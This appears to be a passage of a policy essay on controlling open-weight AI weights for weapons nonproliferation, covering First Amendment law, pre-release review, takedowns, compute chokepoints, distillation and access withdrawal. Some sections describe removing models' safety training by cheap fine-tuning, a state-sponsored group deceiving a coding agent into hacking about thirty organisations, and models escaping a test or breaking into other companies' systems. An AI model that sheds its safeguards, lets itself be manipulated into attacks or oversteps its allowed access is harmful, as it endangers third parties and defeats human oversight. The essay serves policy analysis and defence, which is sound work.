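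Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained code, but required a licence for the same material in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government could regulate what code does if the rule passed "intermediate scrutiny". Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. The court sent *Junger* back to the lower court because the export rules had since changed. A year later the Second Circuit used the same test in *Corley* to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

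The litigation over printable guns produced even less law on speech. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for making a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the State Department had them taken down. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, 2–1, to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that files released in the meantime would stay online forever, even if the government won.

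The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change on procedural grounds. In 2020 the administration moved most such files to the Commerce Department's control and wrote an exception into section 734.7. Under that exception, a file ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun stays under the EAR even if someone posts it online. The Ninth Circuit let the transfer go ahead in 2021, holding that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing it.

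For weights, the exception matters more than the rulings because it shows that the US government can narrow the "published" exemption for a type of file it considers dangerous, and it provides a template for doing so.

### Code, speech or a working device?

Weights resemble source code in that both determine what a computer does, but people write and read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Under the Supreme Court's test, conduct counts as expression if someone intends to convey a particular message and viewers would probably understand it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* goes further and argues that weights would nearly always fail this test, because nobody writes them and almost nobody can read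 them.

There are good arguments that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. A researcher who releases weights tells colleagues something about how her method works, and they need the file to test her claims. An essay in Lawfare contends that language models are models of "pure speech" and deserve the strictest protection. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases his argument on people's right to receive information and on companies' editorial choices about training data and guardrails. His argument is stronger for a model's answers than for the file of weights, and other scholars dispute that even the answers are protected. The law professor Salib thinks the answers are nobody's protected speech, though he accepts that the First Amendment gives some, weaker protection to tools that help people speak.

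That also seems the best description of weights. A weights file, like a printable-gun file, does something when a machine runs it, but it can do thousands of things, many of which help people write, translate and argue. A court that saw weights as a tool for speech would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and preventing mass-casualty weapons is plainly the kind of important government interest that test requires.

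However, a language model is often dangerous because of the text it produces. If a rule blocks a model for explaining how to make a toxin, a judge could conclude that the government objects to the information and apply a much stricter test. The government would have an easier case with a genome model that designs DNA sequences, because DNA sequences are more like components than opinions.

A state might also win under the stricter test. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups. But that ban covered only help coordinated with a group, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone.

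### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because without them, a court that found weights to be speech could strike down the whole system in the first lawsuit. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, had similarly warned that US measures on open models might need tailoring to satisfy the First Amendment.

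The standard safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a board that licensed films. The Court held that the board had to decide quickly and that, to ban a film, it had to go to court itself and prove its case. A judge then had to rule promptly. Later cases added that officials need clear criteria.

US export law falls well short of this. The 2018 export control act exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review, and the government can send an "is informed" letter without publishing its criteria. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and congressional overrides whenever the government restricts a model.

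Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions, while Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left few ways to regulate open-weight models. Export cases usually concern sales to particular buyers, so Cremean's prediction is probably less reliable for the publication of weights. People who regard weights as pure speech would object to a licence requirement whatever safeguards it included.

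### What a Security Council duty could add

A duty imposed by the UN Security Council would not override the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that an international agreement can free the government from constitutional limits, and in 2008 it held that some duties under the UN Charter have no direct force in American courts without legislation. That same year, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a measure implementing a Security Council asset freeze because it violated fundamental rights.

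The duty could still help a government in three situations. If a statute is ambiguous, a judge could use the resolution to interpret it, much as the Haarlem court apparently did. If no statute exists, as in the Netherlands in 2012, the duty would give parliament a reason to pass one. If a court is weighing free speech against security, the duty would be evidence that the danger is serious and that other countries must act too. Provided those countries complied, a developer would find it harder to argue that stopping one release is pointless because someone abroad will publish an equivalent model.

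The word "appropriate" in paragraph 3 also leaves room for constitutional limits. A state that reviewed releases quickly and under judicial supervision could reasonably say it had done what was appropriate.

### A clause limited to review before release

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Review therefore has to come before publication, so a clause could apply only to unpublished weights, and only to models that cross a compute threshold or were trained mainly on biological sequences.

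Suppose a developer wants to release such a model on 1 June. It notifies the government on 1 April and gives testers access. The testers have 45 days to determine whether the model, after fine-tuning to remove its refusals, gives substantially more help with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon than models people can already download. If they find nothing or miss the deadline, the developer may publish. If they find a serious danger, the government has seven days to ask a judge to extend the block. It must prove its case, in a closed hearing if necessary. Meanwhile, the developer can retrain the model without the dangerous material and submit it again.

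The clause should let the developer publish its research papers, test scores and criticism of the decision, and it should not apply to anyone who downloads lawfully released weights. These limits would make it easier to argue in court that the government is restricting a file because of what it can do, and they would reduce security only slightly.

The deadline is the hardest part to get right. Forty-five days may be too short to discover everything a new model can do, and an understaffed office would let some dangerous models through. But without a deadline, officials could block a release by never answering, which was one of the faults the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules.

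## What can be done about weights that are already public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can get them back, and Resolution 1540's four duties apply to almost nothing. States can still make the files harder to find and run, regulate companies that offer the models as a service, and guard the physical materials a weapon needs. Most of these measures would stop careless or unskilled people, but only the controls on materials would do much against a determined group that already has the files.

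### The four duties after release

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model later, but it can't close an open one. Their framework is notable because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. (The other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety.)

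Suppose 50,000 people download a weapons-capable model in its first month. The hosting site can count the downloads, but not the copies people make on other drives or pass to friends. A state could register the largest holders, such as cloud companies, but the register would miss the people it most wanted to find.

Securing and physically protecting copies of a public model fails because a thief who cannot reach a data centre's copy can download another. These measures are better suited to materials such as anthrax, where destroying a stray vial leaves one fewer to steal.

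Border controls can also do little to stop public weights from spreading. A student in Nairobi can copy the file from a classmate's drive or a server in Kenya without it crossing a border. If she downloads it from abroad, the transfer looks like any other encrypted traffic.

Export licensing depends on the exporter knowing who the recipient is and what use they have stated. A developer whose weights are already public knows neither, and under most export laws, anyone who passes the file on is sharing something already public. The resolution's separate ban on assisting weapon-makers still applies, no matter where the helper got the file.

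### How capable are public weights?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 among them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot first offered it as a service on 16 July 2026, and Lawfare dates the release of the weights to 27 July.

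Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It measured only cyber skills, so it is not evidence about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

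The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent those attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the versions customers get.

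Researchers often express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago a closed model of similar ability came out. AISI's figures below come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI's come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Similar closed model | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
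| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |

For most of 2025, AISI measured open models' lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 10 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at 4 to 8 months. These estimates compare models that the public can use. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open models, says the gap between open models and those leading developers keep for internal use is probably widening.

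None of these lags was measured on biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its lower weapons threshold, and other closed developers reported similar results that summer. If biological skill follows general skill, a lag of four to eight months would have brought public weights to Opus 4's level between about September 2025 and January 2026. Those reports were partly precautionary, so reaching the same level would not prove that an open model could help someone build a weapon.

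There is little direct evidence on biology. When CAISI asked models a set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered far more of them, and in more detail, than the US models, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Reflection, a US developer, had 20 participants in the planning trial described earlier. Those who used its new open model, Beam, scored 0.4 on average, and those who used Kimi K3 scored 6.6. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

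Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological and chemical risk as "Limited", which means only that Beam adds little risk compared with similar open models. Meta used much the same reasoning in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), where it judged a release unlikely to add catastrophic risk because the model did no better than open models already available. Each judgement may be right about the single release, but it would also be right if every model in the comparison were dangerous.

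### Removing safeguards, and making them last

Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov did the same to a 70-billion-parameter model in about half an hour on one chip. Tse and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

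MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but not that its answer would work in a laboratory.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give only a lower bound on how much the model could be misused. The testers tried to get around its safeguards with cleverly worded requests, which GLM-5.2 resisted moderately well. They didn't test a version with the safeguards removed, which is what a serious attacker would use.

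Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated attackers, and the protection held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat both this defence and a similar one.

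Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

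This is the most promising result so far, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The experiment also used small models, and a larger one might infer some of what the filter had removed.

Training data has to be filtered before training, so filtering can't help with a model that is already public. Developers haven't necessarily adopted it for newer models either. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for duplicates, personal details and sexual content, among other things, but lists filters for specific harms as future work. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure is for the model as released, before anyone has altered it.

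### Testing the next model before release

Testing before release gives a developer its last chance to withhold the weights. The test should measure what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and cyber tasks. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models.

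Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protections later. A developer might have to stop an open release over a result that would lead it to strengthen the filters on a closed model.

The timing of the Kimi K3 assessment suggests that governments could carry out such reviews. Moonshot offered the model as a service for 11 days before releasing the weights, and the two institutes published their findings on the seventh day. However, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and neither government had the power to delay the release.

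The United States already has a review programme, but it excludes open models. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said the framework exempted open-weight models for now, but that they were considering extending it. The administration has kept the text secret, so outsiders can't see what a test involves or what happens to a model that does badly.

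MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. They opposed talk of export controls on Chinese models and, in his view, won more than they needed. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. The closed version 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to test version 1.1 more strictly than version 1.2.

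Critics of an extension argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true but doesn't quite answer the objection, since the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better reply is that the government should test what a model can do with its safeguards removed.

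Pre-release testing could keep a dangerous new ability off the internet, but a determined user would get around the testing by using an older model or one from a developer that hadn't taken part. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so a purely American review would miss them unless the United States made testing a condition of selling in the American market, as MacCarthy proposes.

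The Chinese government could do more but has not settled its position. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. In October, a Chinese proposal for new export controls made foreign users fear losing access to future models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) read the proposal as a sign that Beijing wanted to show it could stop the releases without yet doing so.

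### Hosting sites

Most people get public weights from a few large sites, above all Hugging Face. A government could order such a site to remove a dangerous model and any altered versions that other users have posted. According to Lawfare, ideas under discussion in Washington include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table".

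Removal would stop most casual users and nearly all businesses. The size of the largest models is another obstacle. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes and would take about 62 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. But a determined user could find a host in another country or use file-sharing software, where each downloader also supplies the file to others.

MacCarthy accepts that some copies would survive and compares the ban to gun control, which he says has made people safer even though criminals can still get guns. A ban would push dangerous models into the same hidden markets as stolen credit cards, where most people never go. The comparison works well for common crimes, where each offender deterred means less harm, but less well for biological weapons, because a single group could do enormous damage and the most capable group is also the most likely to find another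 copy. Takedowns are still useful against impulsive or unskilled people, as long as nobody treats them as containment.

Takedowns work best in the first hours after a leak, before many people have finished downloading the weights, when quick removal might greatly reduce the number of copies. Months later, removal would mainly inconvenience researchers.

### Cloud computing and chips

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be something people can't copy. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because the weights are useless without chips to run them.

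At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs at least 35 Nvidia H100 chips to run, and few people own that many. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A cloud company could ask for identification from anyone who rents that many linked chips, and question new customers that have no apparent business.

But this obstacle shrinks quickly as models get smaller. Beam has 501 billion parameters, which would fit on four H100s at half a byte each. Hedlin notes that some open models run on a personal device. Existing chip controls apply at a much larger scale, since the US licence threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough for more than 20 copies of Kimi K3.

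Renting chips also avoids many of the controls on buying them. A report by the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was getting around chip export controls through the cloud. If remote access is outside US export law, as Mayer Brown concludes, requiring cloud companies to check their customers would probably take new legislation. Even then, a user could register a plausible company, rent in a country without such a law, or choose a model small enough to run at home.

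Chip controls are more useful against future models than against those already released. Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's newest chips for four weeks in just one stage of Beam's training, and a data-centre operator can hardly overlook a customer of that size.

### Services built on public weights

Many businesses use open models without downloading the weights. They send requests to a company such as Fireworks AI, which runs the model for them and can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. The Truth on the Market essay *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for dropping export controls on models and argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act.

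The same rules on dangerous biological and chemical requests should apply to every large AI service, whether or not the weights behind it are public. Otherwise a customer Anthropic had blocked could take the same questions to a less careful company running an open model. These rules would reach people who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves, and would create records that police could use. Someone with enough chips could still avoid the rules by running the model privately.

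### Purchasing bans and the case for openness

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The chairmen called their use a security risk that would take years to reverse, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American alternatives.

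Such bans could reduce the government's dependence on Chinese software. They would do almost nothing to further the aims of Resolution 1540, because they cover only federal contracts and wouldn't stop a terrorist group from getting the weights. At most, losing customers might make a developer more willing to accept safety tests.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. They have a clear commercial interest, especially Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run the models. But there are good arguments on their side. An August essay in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to build a leading model. If the United States stopped publishing its own models, they would probably use Chinese ones, and just as many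 weights would be public.

The June 2026 directive strengthened the case for open weights abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as one of several hedges against another sudden loss of access. No government can switch off a model that runs on a user's own machines, whether the user is a hospital or a weapon-maker.

Another Just Security essay argues against export controls on open models because developers would have to check every user, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. This argument is convincing against licensing each download, but less so against a short review before release, after which anyone could download a model that had passed. Such a review is compatible with Hedlin's proposal that the United States make safer open models a national priority, and the work on filtered training data gives some idea of how developers might build them.

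### Materials that people can't download

A model can explain how to make a weapon, but the maker still needs the ingredients. Resolution 1540 already requires controls on pathogens, chemicals and nuclear material. Those controls work the same way whether the buyer learned the method from a closed model, a public one or a textbook, so they don't depend on tracking down copies of the weights.

For biological weapons, the most obvious place to add a check is the sale of custom-made DNA. Many suppliers already compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens, often voluntarily. Governments could make this compulsory and require suppliers to verify their customers. They could also extend the checks to machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. Even a state with no AI developer or large data centre could take these steps, which would meet a duty it already has.

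A determined group can try to get around these controls too. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals for its sarin through front companies. AI may also weaken the checks, so developers now test whether their models can design DNA that passes a supplier's screening. But a group still has to approach a supplier, pay for a delivery and do laboratory work that remains difficult for novices. Each step gives investigators a chance to detect the group, which they don't get when someone copies a file.

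### What should a clause say about published weights?

A clause that covered every existing copy would turn thousands of students and companies into unlicensed holders of a weapons-related item, and no state could enforce it. The clause should therefore exempt people who download weights the developer lawfully released, as the AI Diffusion Rule and most export laws do in some form.

The exemption for published weights shouldn't cover stolen or leaked ones. Otherwise, a thief could free a closed model from control by posting it online. People who knowingly redistribute stolen or leaked weights should be liable, and hosts should have to remove the files once officials notify them. Someone who downloaded the weights without knowing where they came from should not face punishment.

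The main duties should fall on future releases, through the time-limited review described in the previous section. The threshold for that review would have to be well below the 10²⁶ operations in the 2025 rule. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection first trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that stage took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the 2025 threshold. Later training added more, but the total probably still fell short. A clause should also treat a substantially improved version of a public model as a new release. If a laboratory fine-tunes public weights on confidential pathogen data, the result is a new file with a known holder, and all four duties can apply to it until someone publishes it.

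Hosts need narrower duties that depend on what each host does. A site that stores files should have to remove a model, and recognisable copies of it, after an official finding that a court can review. It shouldn't have to test everything its users upload. A company that runs models for customers should have to screen for weapons-related requests and report serious ones.

The state could keep a public list of the models already in circulation that its testers consider weapons-capable, and of the large services that offer them. DNA suppliers and the police could use the list to learn what an unskilled person can now get help with, and adjust their checks. The list would fall far short of an inventory of copies.

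## Would controls on weights slow the spread of weapons capability, and at what cost?

Controls on a closed model's weights can delay the spread of its abilities, but only until someone else offers an equally capable model without controls. At the current pace, that delay is probably a matter of months. Guarding the weights file places very little burden on the public, but cutting off foreign users or banning publication can impose a large one.

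### How much time a control buys

Suppose a developer finishes a weapons-capable model and keeps the weights. Without controls, a thief or a careless partner would let the file out after s months. If controls prevent that, outsiders have to wait L months for an open-weight model to catch up. The control therefore buys this many months:

gain = L − s

If the leak would have come after the open model anyway, the control buys nothing.

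Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Estimates vary even for a single model. DeepSeek put its V4 three to six months behind, according to Lawfare, while US government testers put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

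| Lag of open-weight models | Gain if the file would have leaked at once | Gain if it would have leaked after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | None |

If the lag halves from four months to two, preventing a leak at two months gains no time. The average gain is also smaller if the leak might not have happened even without controls. With a four-month lag, if controls cut the chance of a leak at two months from 20% to 5%, the average gain is 15% of two months, or about nine days.

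These lags are measured between public releases, but developers often use a model internally first. A model used inside the company for three months before release needs guarding for about seven months rather than four. Each new model also starts a new delay, so good security would keep a terrorist group about four months behind the best public closed models instead of level with them. But for any particular ability, such as planning the production of a certain toxin, the delay ends permanently once a model with public weights has that ability.

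All of this assumes that weapons skills spread at the same rate as general ones, which nobody has measured.

### Distillation and the accusation of September 2026

Rivals can shorten the lag through distillation, training their own models on a closed model's answers without access to its weights. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

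The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that strip out customer details, and proxy services that hide where requests come from. Some requests were for a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, reasoning that developers usually hide. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

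China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies that distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It denied distillation on an "industrial scale", but did not say that the six companies had never distilled an American model.

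Chinese researchers have described training models on the outputs of US models in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, a Shanghai university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Such papers confirm the practice, but not the scale or the deception that the US agencies alleged.

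According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that it had traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Per-account limits would therefore do little unless the developer could also tell which accounts belonged together.

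The US agencies suggested that developers secretly alter the answers their models give to customers suspected of distillation. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. For a vaccine researcher, that could be worse than an open refusal.

### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Published evidence suggests that distillation helps much more with some skills than with others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on competition mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, against 71.5% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, where guessing would score about 25%.

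*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model with 3 billion parameters. Training on reasoning from leading American models raised its score on school mathematics from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems it reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mainly gives a model a start in a new field. The developer must then run long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, and these account for a growing share of the final result.

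The disagreement matters for Kimi K3, which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Other American models could still have contributed.

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design. The second account fits the experiments better. If it is right, Chinese developers would keep advancing without distillation, but they would lag somewhat further behind, which would make guarding weights more valuable.

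These experiments tested mathematics and science questions, not weapons skills. A weapons skill is easier to distil because it is narrow, but it also depends on detailed knowledge, which small distilled models retain poorly. The big developers also try to block the answers a distiller would need, and even millions of answers on other subjects, such as coding, contain little virology.

A terrorist group is unlikely to run a distillation campaign itself, but it would benefit if a company ran one and published the resulting weights. At least four of the six companies accused of distillation publish models. Guarding the original weights does not stop this, but it keeps would-be distillers on a service the developer can monitor, whereas a thief with the weights could generate unlimited training data in private.

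### Training an equal model from scratch

Better training methods roughly halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In a formula:

operations needed after t months = original operations × (½)^(t/8)

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three. At the same rate, matching GPT-4, which cost about $78 million to train, would have cost roughly $3.5 million three years later. Cheaper and faster chips reduce the cost further.

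The eight-month figure comes from research published in early 2024, before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI thinks those models brought an unusually large gain in efficiency. It estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as many. Efficiency may therefore be improving faster now than the eight-month figure suggests.

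Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Far more groups can afford to train a specialised biological model than a large language model, so guarding the biological model's weights could delay the spread of capability even less.

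To train a model, a group needs money and people who know how to do it. Most terrorist organisations therefore cannot train one, but they would not have to if a single capable laboratory published its results.

### Misuse of the developer's own service

Some attackers don't need a model's weights or a copy of its abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told the model it was doing defensive security tests. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. It also invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work.

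The group used ordinary commercial accounts, so even perfect protection of the weights would have made no difference. But Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model was running on its service. A provider could likewise notice a customer who seeks help with a pathogen.

### What the June 2026 withdrawal cost

The clearest evidence on the drawbacks comes from the 18 days in June 2026 when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from all users. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses that had built the model into their work had to stop mid-task and usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who reached the model through large cloud companies also lost access. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

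Woodward and Rogoyski worry most about defenders. An attacker can use a public model or disguise an account, while a hospital or ministry that obeys the rules loses its best tool. Open models can partly replace it. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Allies have also sought firmer guarantees of access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for the most advanced systems.

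The withdrawal may also have pushed customers towards Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. They add that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026.

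That evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the directive, so the directive can explain the advertising but not the model's development. Most of the rise on OpenRouter also came before the directive, and Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude probably do so outside OpenRouter. Still, a foreign government that watched the withdrawal has a good reason to keep an open model in reserve.

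When users move to their own copies of open models, fewer requests pass through a provider that screens them, which makes weapons control harder. An ordinary business that makes this move creates little danger, though.

### Obstacles to safety testing

Export controls can also hinder people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that one round of biological tests may need several permissions from two US departments, because testers write prompts, read answers and share reports with foreign colleagues.

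American testers face a separate legal risk because US rules forbid them to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not apply to someone who tests a model in good faith, but the government has not clearly said so, and a tester could fear prison. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

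These problems come from existing controls on biological information, so they would remain without controls on weights, but controls on weights could add to them. A British government laboratory that wanted to fine-tune a covered model on its own computers would need a copy, and might need a licence to get one. If the licence took a month, a quarter of a four-month lead would have passed before the work began.

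Bloomfield and colleagues propose exceptions for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. A similar exception could cover weights, if testers guarded them as well as the developer does. Where possible, testers could avoid the transfer by working on the developer's machines.

### Countries without their own developers

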